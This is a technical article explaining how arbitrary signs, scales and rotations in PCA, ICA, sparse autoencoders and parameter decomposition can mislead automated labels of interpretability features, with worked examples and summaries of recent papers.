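# Sign, scale and rotation symmetries in learned decompositions, and how they mislead feature explanations

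## What a learned decomposition is, and which of its numbers are arbitrary

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It works with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, and the network stores them in large matrices. The network computes activations anew for each input, layer by layer. At one layer, the activations for one word of a text form a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

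Early researchers tried to explain networks one neuron, or one entry of the activation vector, at a time, and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind much of the later work, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space, and the concept's intensity corresponds to the distance along that direction. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers fit an algorithm that rewrites the activations, or the weights, as a sum of simpler parts. This fitted sum is called a learned decomposition, and each part is a component. The methods differ in what they require of the components.

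Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later direction is the one along which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions. Networks may well represent more concepts than that, and Sharkey and colleagues give this as a key reason the method is used less than it was.

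Independent component analysis (ICA) finds components that are as statistically independent as possible, meaning that the activation of one carries as little information as possible about the activations of the others. The components' directions do not have to be at right angles.

A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list z of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the learned directions and b is a constant offset. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual ways of making most latents zero also force the rest to be positive.

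Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each the outer product of two vectors. They split 24 matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, assigns each one a causal importance between 0 and 1 on every input, which estimates how much the model needs it. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at each position in a text.

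### Reading, writing and contributing

In all these methods, a component has a read direction and a write direction. The dot product of the read direction with the input gives the component's activation, before any threshold or rescaling. This activation is a single number that gives the strength and sign of the component's response, though the literature also uses "activations" for the network's whole vector. The component's contribution is its activation times its write direction, and this is what it adds to the output.

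In PCA, the read and write directions are the same vector. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder holds the read directions and the decoder holds the write directions. For a subcomponent UVᵀ in parameter decomposition, V is the read direction and U is the write direction.

A component with read direction (1, 0) and write direction (0, 2) receives the input (3, 1). Its activation is 3×1 + 1×0 = 3, so its contribution is 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6).

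If we reverse both directions, the component reads with (−1, 0) and writes with (0, −2). The activation on the same input is then −3, and the contribution is −3 × (0, −2), which is still (0, 6). Later layers receive only the contribution, so the reversal doesn't affect them. The contribution also stays at (0, 6) if we multiply the original read direction by 10 and divide the original write direction by 10, because the activation rises to 30 while the write direction shrinks to (0, 0.2).

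A component's polarity is the choice of which direction to call positive. The choice is arbitrary, but once it is made, the sign of an activation is meaningful. Under the original convention, the input (−3, 1) gives an activation of −3 and a contribution of (0, −6), so it pushes the output in the opposite direction from the earlier input. The two inputs also push in opposite directions under the reversed convention. An activation of −3 alone doesn't show that the component suppresses anything, meaning that it lowers the probability of some output or the strength of another component. That depends on the contribution and on what later layers do with it. Reversing only one of the component's two vectors reverses every contribution and produces a different component.

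### One product, many factorizations

The example is the smallest case of a general fact about matrices. Put the write directions of k components side by side as the columns of a matrix U and the read directions as the columns of V. Together the components then act on an input through the product UVᵀ. For any invertible k-by-k matrix A,

UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ),

because A and its inverse cancel in the middle. The new factors UA and A⁻¹Vᵀ describe a different set of components with exactly the same total effect. With a single component, A is just a number, and the flip above is the case A = −1.

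With more components, A can also mix them. If one component reads v₁ and writes u₁, and another reads v₂ and writes u₂, their joint effect stays the same when the first reads v₁ − v₂ instead and the second writes u₁ + u₂ instead. An explainer (the person or language model that labels components) would see different activations in the two cases and could well describe different concepts.

The same algebra applies when the second factor holds the components' activations over a dataset instead of their read directions. The survey *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives this form. The algebra requires the two factors to be multiplied directly, so a threshold between reading and writing, as in a sparse autoencoder, rules out most choices of A.

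A symmetry, or "gauge freedom" in a term borrowed from physics, is a change to a decomposition's numbers that leaves everything it reconstructs the same. Networks have similar symmetries of their own. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the example of two language models that compute the same function even though coordinate 17 in one is minus coordinate 203 in the other.

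Sweeney also measured the effect of ignoring sign changes. In one test, Sweeney reordered a model's internal coordinates and reversed some of their signs, then carried over a small add-on that fine-tuning had produced for classifying film reviews by sentiment. Adjusting the add-on for both the new order and the new signs kept accuracy at 0.944, compared with 0.945 before the move. Adjusting it only for the order reduced accuracy to 0.523, the level of the model without the add-on.

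### How extra requirements shrink the choice

If a method optimizes only reconstruction, any invertible A is allowed. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) states this for the linear autoencoder, which has no threshold between its encoder and decoder. The autoencoder's training objective has the same value for every invertible A, so it gives no basis for choosing one set of components over another.

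Penalizing large weights in both factors restricts the choice of A. Stretching one factor shrinks the other, and the sum of the squared entries in A and its inverse is smallest when A neither stretches nor shrinks anything. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the penalty leaves only the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space. Requiring the directions to have unit length and stand at right angles allows the same matrices.

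A rotation is harmless to anyone who uses all the components together. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes a short proof that any linear predictor built on the full set of activations has an exact counterpart after the rotation. But labels are attached to components one at a time, and the rotation changes each component's activation. PCA removes most of the freedom to rotate by ranking its directions by variance. ICA does so by requiring the components to be independent, a property that a rotation generally destroys.

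Requiring sparsity can also rule out most rotations. Suppose only the first of two components is active, with activations (5, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives roughly (3.5, 3.5), which uses two components instead of one. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove the general version in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Under a condition that keeps distinct sparse codes distinct, the only square matrices that turn every code with at most k active components into another such code are those that reorder the components and multiply each by a non-zero number, which may be negative. The order, scale and sign of the components therefore remain arbitrary.

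The theorem also guarantees that enough data will determine everything else. For 100 components with three active at a time, the explicit construction in the paper uses about 78 billion samples, and a randomized version uses about 650,000. Fewer might also be enough, but these figures are for a dictionary far smaller than the ones researchers fit to language models, and they assume exact reconstruction.

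Fixing the length of every write direction removes the arbitrary scale. The sign is still arbitrary, because a vector and its negative have the same length. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) describes the remaining ambiguity in order and sign as well known since the development of ICA. A decomposition with three components still has 48 equivalent descriptions, which is six possible orders times eight sign patterns.

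Non-negativity fixes the sign of each component but not its scale. If both factors can contain only numbers that are zero or above, flipping a component would make its entries negative. Multiplying one factor by 10 and dividing the other by 10 still satisfies the constraint. Non-negativity can also still allow mixing. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) states that the factorization is unique, up to order and scale, exactly when every invertible matrix that does more than reorder or rescale the components would make some entry negative.

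Fu and colleagues call the leftover reordering and rescaling unavoidable "but also inconsequential in most applications". That is fair for the applications they have in mind, such as identifying the minerals in a satellite image, where the shape of each part is the result and its order and size don't matter. But order and size can matter in labelling, where somebody reads the numbers and describes them in words.

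A symmetry is also narrower than the instability researchers often report in sparse autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues count two training runs as agreeing if their directions and activations approximately match after reordering and sign changes. Real runs often fail even this generous test. Nelson and colleagues also prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders that reconstruct equally accurately but activate different latents on the same inputs, a disagreement that changing signs or sizes cannot remove.

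### How components get their labels

A decomposition can have tens of thousands of components, too many to describe by hand, so most labels are generated automatically. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the network over a large body of text, record each component's activations, and collect passages where it is strongly active. They then ask a language model what those passages have in common.

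To label each subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues take up to 30 passages of 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) in which the subcomponent's causal importance at the central token exceeds 0.1. They list these passages in a prompt, with the causal importance and the activation printed beside each token where the subcomponent is in use. The prompt also includes tables of the tokens most closely associated with the subcomponent, as input and as prediction. They ask for a label of eight words with a short justification.

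In simulation scoring, a language model is given only the label and predicts the activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded values. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the texts that should activate the component. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens within a text are the right ones. In intruder detection, the model works without a label and has to find the one text that does not activate the component among several that do.

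An arbitrary sign can affect which passages someone selects. Ranking texts from the highest activation down shows one end of the component's range, and after a sign flip the same ranking rule shows the other end. Selecting by causal importance avoids this, because removing a subcomponent removes the whole product UVᵀ, which the flip doesn't change. Scale doesn't affect the ranking within one component, but it does affect which inputs pass a fixed cutoff. In the example, a threshold of 5 excludes the input (3, 1) when its activation is 3 and includes it when its activation is 30.

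The arbitrary scale and sign can also affect the activation values printed in the prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of the write direction, which cancels the free scale. In the example, this gives 3 × 2 = 6 before the rescaling and 30 × 0.2 = 6 after it. Flipping the sign still turns 6 into −6, so they tell the language model in the prompt that the absolute sign is arbitrary. They add that the relative sign within a subcomponent is meaningful, since positive and negative activations may belong to two distinct roles. Without this warning, the model may interpret a column of negative numbers as suppression.

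Explanation scores only partly guard against these symmetries. Correlation is unaffected by a positive change of scale, but flipping a feature's sign while keeping the predictions the same turns a simulation score of 0.8 into −0.8, so a sound description can fail only because of a sign convention. Good scores are also weak evidence. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with randomized weights, and in many settings, especially in larger models, the labels scored about as well under fuzzing as those from properly trained models. Sharkey and colleagues note that strongly activating examples often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. A plausible label therefore does not show that a method has picked the right rotation.

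Bushnaq and colleagues use intruder detection to test whether the texts that activate a subcomponent belong together. The judge never sees the subcomponent's label, so a subcomponent can pass even if its label describes the opposite of its effect.

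## Principal and independent component analysis: arbitrary signs, scales and rotations

PCA starts from the covariance matrix C of the activations, after subtracting their mean. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The directions that PCA returns are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors that C stretches without turning:

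Cv = λv.

If v is a unit eigenvector of the covariance matrix C, then Cv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives C(−v) = λ(−v), so −v is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. PCA uses the same vector to compute a component's activation and to reconstruct the data, so reversing it changes the activation from v·x to −v·x but does not change the component's contribution, (v·x)v. Two programs may therefore correctly return opposite signs for the same data.

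Setting each direction to unit length fixes the scale, but only by convention. Some analysts also divide each activation by its standard deviation, √λ, so an activation of 3 means three standard deviations from the average rather than three units of the original space.

### When two axes nearly tie

Suppose two eigenvectors v and w have the same eigenvalue. Then

C(av + bw) = aλv + bλw = λ(av + bw)

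for any numbers a and b, so every direction in the plane of v and w is an eigenvector with variance λ. Any two perpendicular axes in that plane satisfy the definition of PCA equally well. Exact ties are rare in real data. Near ties have almost the same effect, because sampling error then decides where the axes fall.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the horizontal coordinate rises with the formality of a text, and the vertical coordinate rises with how long ago its events took place. We run PCA on 2,500 texts, then on another 2,500 from the same source. The table also includes two formal texts, one about ancient history at (2, 2) and one about this morning's news at (2, −2).

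| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal variance | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Vertical variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.02 |
| Angle of the first axis | 0° | 38° |
| Activation on the history text | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Activation on the news text | 2.0 | 0.35 |

The angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b), where a and b are the two variances and c is the covariance. In the second sample, tan 2θ = 0.04/0.01 = 4, so θ is about 38 degrees. No entry of the matrix changed by more than 0.02, which is ordinary sampling error for 2,500 texts.

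An explainer who sees both texts among the strong examples in the first sample might write "formal writing". In the second sample the news text is no longer among them, so the label might become "formal writing about the past". Yet the old axis captures almost as much variance in the second sample as the new one does, 1.01 compared with 1.026. Had the two variances been 4 and 1, the same small changes would have turned the axis by less than half a degree. A principal component's label is therefore less stable the closer its eigenvalue is to the neighbouring ones.

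### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presents ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only "up to the second order", meaning that it makes the components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) illustrates the difference with a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability 1/4. The two numbers are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the first is 1, the second must be 0.

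If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, they become the corners of a square, at roughly (±0.71, ±0.71). Now the first coordinate carries no information about the second. The variance is the same in every direction before and after the rotation, so PCA cannot distinguish the two sets of axes, but a test of independence can, because the coordinates are independent only after the rotation. Rotating by a further 90 degrees maps the square onto itself. This swaps the coordinates and changes the sign of one, but they remain independent, so no test of independence can distinguish the new axes from the previous ones.

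### What whitening leaves open

Hyvärinen and Oja model the observed vector x as a mixture x = As, where s holds the independent sources and both A and s are unknown. In their example, two people speak in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. When researchers apply ICA to a language model, x is an activation vector, the columns of A are the write directions, and the rows of A's inverse are the read directions.

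Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means transforming them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. If E holds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and D its eigenvalues, the whitened vector is

x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x.

Whitening changes the mixing matrix from A to Ã = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ A. The sources are uncorrelated, and we can give them variance one because their scale is free, so the covariance of the whitened data x̃ is ÃÃᵀ. Whitening also makes this covariance the identity matrix. Therefore ÃÃᵀ = I, and Ã must be orthogonal, which means it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

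Whitening reduces the number of unknowns because the remaining mixing matrix must be orthogonal. An arbitrary matrix in n dimensions has n² unknown entries, while an orthogonal one has only n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For 100 dimensions the count falls from 10,000 to 4,950, and Hyvärinen and Oja remark that whitening "solves half of the problem of ICA". Variances and covariances cannot determine the orthogonal matrix. For any orthogonal matrix Q, the covariance of Qx̃ is QIQᵀ = I, the same as that of the whitened data x̃, and all its eigenvalues are equal.

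### How non-Gaussianity picks the rotation

A sum of independent random variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. A wrong rotation yields sums of several sources, so an algorithm can look for the sources by finding the directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

One measure of this is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a distribution with heavy tails, and negative for a flat one. If a direction at angle θ reads the mixture y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ of two independent sources, then

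kurt(y) = cos⁴θ · kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ · kurt(s₂).

In the four-point example, each source has a kurtosis of −2 when scaled to variance one. The absolute value of kurt(y) is 2 when y equals one of the sources and falls to 1 halfway between them. It has four peaks around the circle, at s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂. In n dimensions there are 2n peaks, two for each component. Each component's two peaks are equally high because y and −y have the same fourth power, so the search may end on either.

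The formula also shows why one source may be Gaussian. If s₂ is, its term vanishes and the remaining one peaks at s₁. After whitening, s₂ is then the only direction left at right angles. If both sources are Gaussian, the kurtosis is zero at every angle. No cleverer statistic would help, because the joint density of two whitened Gaussians,

p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2),

depends only on the distance from the origin and looks the same after any rotation. In a larger mixture, several Gaussian sources blur only the subspace that they span, and ICA can still recover the others.

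A few non-Gaussian distributions also have zero kurtosis, so a general proof needs more than kurtosis. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* credits Comon with a proof through the Darmois–Skitovich theorem and supplies a simpler one. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. A rotation that mixed two sources would produce two such sums. They could be independent only if both sources were Gaussian, which the assumption of at most one Gaussian source rules out.

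Independent component analysis cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the sources s, whatever their distributions, because a change to any of these can be cancelled by a change in the mixing matrix A. Hyvärinen and Oja fix the scale by giving each source a variance of one, and they call the remaining sign ambiguity "insignificant in most applications". In their demonstration, the recovered signals come out upside down. This is harmless for recorded voices, since an inverted sound wave sounds the same, but it can mislead an explainer who reads the signal's values as text.

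These guarantees all assume that the data are a mixture of independent sources, with no more sources than dimensions. If the data do not meet these conditions, the algorithm still returns directions, but Hyvärinen and Oja explain that these are only the most non-Gaussian projections of the data. Data from language models may well meet neither condition, so whether the directions mean anything there is an empirical question.

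### ICA on language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied independent component analysis to three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. At each layer they collected one million activation vectors from random positions in a text corpus. They scaled every vector to length one, subtracted the mean, whitened the result and ran Hyvärinen's FastICA, a standard algorithm. They also analysed each model's table of token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model adds context.

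FastICA updates its directions until they stop changing, ignoring sign flips. The usual stopping rule rejects a whole layer if even one component keeps moving, and on GPT-2 Small it accepted only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling the vectors and accepting a layer once 95 percent of its components had settled raised the number to 10. If a layer still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again. They mark the unsettled components as unstable. Settling shows only that a component stopped moving within one run. It doesn't show that a fresh sample of text would give the same axis, which was the difficulty in the PCA example.

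The fitted directions had much higher kurtosis than random directions, and higher than the write directions of public sparse autoencoders. This mainly confirms that the algorithm worked, since it searches for non-Gaussian directions. Liu and Han also measured how many tokens, counting back from the active one, are enough to reproduce a strong activation of each component with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens (correlations from −0.41 to −0.50). Choosing a rotation by non-Gaussianity may therefore favour components for single words and short phrases, which are also the easiest to label.

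### Labels for one side at a time

Because the sign of an ICA direction is arbitrary, Liu and Han attach each label to one side of a component and allow the two sides to have different labels. They rank components by the absolute value of the activation and use the sign to pick the side. For example, a GPT-2 Small component labelled "After" has an activation of −22.4 on the word "after" in a sentence about going out to play after finishing homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changes the activation to −1.0, so a large negative value marks the presence of the word. Liu and Han print test sentences of this kind for four components. The labelled side is negative for three of them, and a reader who took the minus sign to mean absence or suppression would misread all three.

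The main audit covered 50 settled components drawn at random from each model. For each component, expert annotators tried to label the side with the strongest example. They read the top passages, looked at weak and opposite-sign examples when the pattern was unclear, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component. Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words. Others tracked phrases, topics or repetitions further back in the text. A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels with fresh pairs of sentences, and judged 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. Many labels had to be made more precise. For example, "Gaming language" became "video-game discourse".

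These tests are stronger evidence than a label that merely sounds plausible, because a wrong label could have failed them. But the annotators labelled only ICA components, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that even arbitrary directions can yield convincing explanations. The audit therefore cannot establish that ICA's rotation is easier to label than PCA's. It also covers only one side of each component, so it doesn't show how often the other side has a distinct meaning.

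Better evidence about the rotation comes from sparse probing, where a simple classifier recognises a concept from only a few components. For both ICA and PCA, Liu and Han split each signed activation s into two non-negative numbers, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so that the classifier could choose one side, as it can with the latents of most sparse autoencoders. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public sparse autoencoders. A rotation doesn't change what a linear classifier can do when it has every signed activation, so ICA's advantage must come from concentrating the information relevant to a concept in fewer components.

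In a second test, Liu and Han switched off the components most closely tied to one class of text, such as world news, and checked whether this impaired the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when they removed a small or moderate number of components. When they removed more, the autoencoders, which have many more latents, matched ICA and sometimes did better. They caution that this benchmark can be sensitive to its settings.

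They also used absolute cosine similarity to find the autoencoder write direction nearest to each ICA component. Most components had a moderately similar counterpart. In nine printed examples, the similarity ranges from 0.08 to 0.75. For the "After" component it is 0.44, and the matching latent was the most active one on the same token. Because the absolute value treats opposite vectors as a match, a high similarity does not show which side of the component the latent corresponds to.

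Comparing the two sets of labels also exposed errors in the autoencoder's labels. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing such labels, described one Gemma latent as positive affirmations and encouragement. The latent's activation was 99.5 on an enthusiastic sentence about a woman's interests and 77.0 when Liu and Han made the subject male. It was 40.75 on an enthusiastic sentence about a man who likes cars and football. They interpreted the latent as closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement alone.

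### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) also chooses directions by their kurtosis, but uses no text. Its method, ROTATE, multiplies one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, by the model's unembedding matrix U, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. ROTATE then measures kurtosis across these token scores, rather than across many inputs as ICA does. High kurtosis here means that a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near zero.

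There was some reason to expect this to work. Other researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each encode a single concept. These neurons' median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and the 95th in OLMo.

ROTATE looks for a vector v, of the same length as w, that minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards kurtosis, and the second penalizes any turn away from the original weights. The method produces v by reflecting w in a plane that it learns by gradient descent. A single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, which fits the finding that two reflections, a true rotation, did practically no better. The method then masks the tokens with extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times. Without the masking, the search keeps returning to the same direction. Each search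 yields what Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel.

ROTATE turns one vector, w, into many separate vectors that together rebuild w only approximately. Despite its name, it therefore does not use a symmetry, since rotating all the components of a decomposition together would preserve their total. ROTATE also treats sign differently from ICA. The kurtosis of v and −v is the same, but the second term of the objective is near 0 for a vector close to w and near 2 for the opposite vector, so each channel takes its sign from the neuron's weights. The order of the channels is still arbitrary. Avrahamy and colleagues ran the method from four random starts on 50 neurons and recovered closely matching channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9, but not always in the same order.

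They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the sentences that fit. Between 46 and 71 percent passed, compared with 33 to 49 percent for sparse-autoencoder latents matched to the same neurons and 17 to 25 percent by chance. The channels clearly did better, but more than half of those in Gemma failed. In a smaller trial, FastICA did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against *ICA Lens*, because FastICA was given only the token embeddings most and least similar to each neuron, rather than a million activations.

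Sign also causes problems when describing what a channel does to the output. Avrahamy and colleagues use skewness, which measures whether the extreme scores are mostly positive or negative. They say that channels with positive skewness promote their tokens and channels with negative skewness suppress them. This holds only while the neuron's activation is positive, as their analysis of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma shows. One of the neuron's output channels has a skewness of −4.1 and strongly negative scores for "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't". On a sentence with the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", the neuron has an activation of −4.53. A negative activation times a negative score is positive, so the neuron promotes those words on this sentence. On technical text about negative and positive quantities, its activation is positive and the same channel suppresses them.

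Another of their examples describes an output channel as "Suppresses riding" without giving the sign of the neuron's activation. If the activation is negative on texts about riding, the channel promotes riding words there, contrary to the label.

For whole neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues avoid the problem by writing two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative. They tried this on 20 Llama neurons, each with two input vectors, one that controls whether the neuron is active and one that sets the sign of its activation. A language model judged which of several descriptions best explained a given example. For positive activations, descriptions that used all channels of the first vector but only the positively skewed channels of the second won 78 percent of their comparisons, compared with 35 percent for descriptions that used all channels of both. For negative activations,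 descriptions that used the negatively skewed channels of the second vector instead of the positively skewed ones won 58 percent, compared with 38 percent for descriptions that used all channels of both.

The split descriptions also beat two established methods in most comparisons on 150 neurons. On moderately strong examples, they won 63 to 69 percent of the time against the best descriptions written from top-activating text. Part of that margin may come from the judging prompt, which favours descriptions that list many themes. Under its rules, a description could win if any one of its themes fitted the example, with no penalty for the others.

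## Sparse autoencoders: a fixed sign and a free scale

Activations in PCA and ICA can take either sign. Most sparse autoencoders rule out negative activations by ending the encoder with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For latent i, with read direction wᵢ and bias bᵢ,

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and zᵢ is what researchers usually mean by the latent's activation. With dᵢ for the latent's write direction, or decoder vector, the reconstruction is

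x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Suppose we multiply wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number c and divide dᵢ by c. Since ReLU(cu) = c·ReLU(u) for any positive c, the activation becomes czᵢ, and the contribution is

(czᵢ)(dᵢ/c) = zᵢdᵢ,

the same as before. We can choose a different c for every latent, so an autoencoder with 65,536 latents has 65,536 arbitrary scales.

The argument fails when c is negative. If c = −1 and the original pre-activation is 3, the original latent contributes 3dᵢ, while the flipped one has a pre-activation of −3 and contributes nothing. If the original pre-activation is −3, the original latent contributes nothing and the flipped one contributes −3dᵢ. Flipping the sign therefore produces a different latent, which responds to the opposite inputs. Unlike an ICA component, a ReLU latent can't take negative values, so the opposite meaning needs a second latent, except in newer autoencoders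 that allow negative activations.

The fixed sign determines which inputs activate a latent, but not how the latent affects the output. A positive activation can still make a word less likely, depending on the decoder direction dᵢ.

### How an L1 penalty exploits the free scale

The classic training loss for a sparse autoencoder is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is meant to push most activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. But if we rescale every latent with c = 0.01, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value while the same latents stay active and the reconstruction stays the same. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that training can make the penalty arbitrarily small this way, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, without making the code sparser.

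The original remedy was to rescale every decoder vector to length one after each training step, and to remove the part of each gradient that would only lengthen or shorten a vector. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Llama Scope* that removing that part adds noise to the optimizer's running averages and makes training less efficient.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a different remedy, which lets the decoder vectors have any length and changes the penalty to

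λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …).

Rescaling a latent multiplies zᵢ by c and divides ‖dᵢ‖ by c, so their product, the length of the latent's contribution, stays the same. Anthropic's researchers considered using this product the most important change to their training method since their 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, and they now think of a latent's activation as zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ rather than zᵢ. After training, they multiply each latent's encoder weights and bias by ‖dᵢ‖ and divide its decoder vector by the same number, which is the rescaling above with c = ‖dᵢ‖. Reconstructions stay the same, and the activation then equals the length of the contribution.

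### Shrinkage and its replacements

Neither remedy stops the L1 penalty from making the contributions themselves too small. Suppose an input contains one concept with strength g, and a latent with a decoder vector of length one represents it. Training then minimizes

(g − z)² + λz,

and the minimum is at z = g − λ/2, or at zero if g is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, concepts of strength 10 and 2 get activations of 9 and 1. The stronger concept now looks nine times as strong as the weaker one instead of five times. This effect, called shrinkage, is not a symmetry, because it changes the reconstruction, and multiplying all the activations by a common factor cannot restore the correct ratio.

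Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage with a number that is 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and lower when they are too short. For L1 autoencoders, this number was below 1 and fell further as λ rose. Their gated autoencoder uses one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate how strongly they are active, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first part. This raised the number to about 1.

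Newer sparse autoencoders mostly avoid this shrinkage. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for a software library, lists L1 and gated autoencoders as legacy designs and recommends JumpReLU and BatchTopK instead. JumpReLU sets every pre-activation below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. In its original form, training penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of their size. BatchTopK developed from TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations on each input and so needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding shrinkage among TopK's advantages.

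Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖), where zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of a latent's contribution. The tanh levels off at 1 and already reaches 0.999 at length 1, so lengthening a contribution beyond that barely increases the penalty. Rescaling a latent leaves zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ unchanged, so it cannot reduce this penalty.

### Rescaling with thresholds and rankings

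A JumpReLU latent keeps its free scale only if its threshold θ is also multiplied by c. Suppose a latent is active with a pre-activation of 3 and a threshold of 2. Rescaling with c = 0.5 lowers the pre-activation to 1.5, which switches the latent off if the threshold stays at 2. Scaling the threshold to 1 as well keeps the latent active, and the longer decoder vector makes up for the smaller activation.

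Converting decoder vectors to unit length also requires rescaling the thresholds, which is easy to overlook. The conversion formulas in Anthropic's 2025 update cover the encoder weights, decoder weights and both sets of biases, but not the thresholds. Anthropic stores each threshold as its logarithm, so a correct conversion must also add log‖dᵢ‖ to the stored value.

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations, so rescaling one latent can change which latents it keeps. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have activations of 3 and 2. The autoencoder keeps the first. If we double the second latent's encoder weights and bias and halve its decoder vector, its activation becomes 4, and the autoencoder keeps it instead. The second latent contributes the same vector when kept as it would have before, but the reconstruction changes because it replaces the first. The ranking is guaranteed to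 stay the same only if all latents are scaled by the same factor.

He et al. restore the freedom to rescale each latent separately by ranking latents by the length of their contribution, zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. They applied this rule in 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and converted the decoder vectors to unit length after training. The documentation for the group's software, OpenMOSS, describes a similar option for other activation functions. If all decoder vectors have unit length, ranking by activation and ranking by contribution length give the same order.

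BatchTopK ranks activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. In *BatchTopK*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) replace the ranking with a single threshold so that the trained autoencoder can run without batches. They take the smallest activation that survives in each batch and average these values to get the threshold. If we rescaled one latent's activations by 0.5, it would need half that threshold to stay active on the same tokens, but all latents share one threshold.

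### Comparing activations across latents

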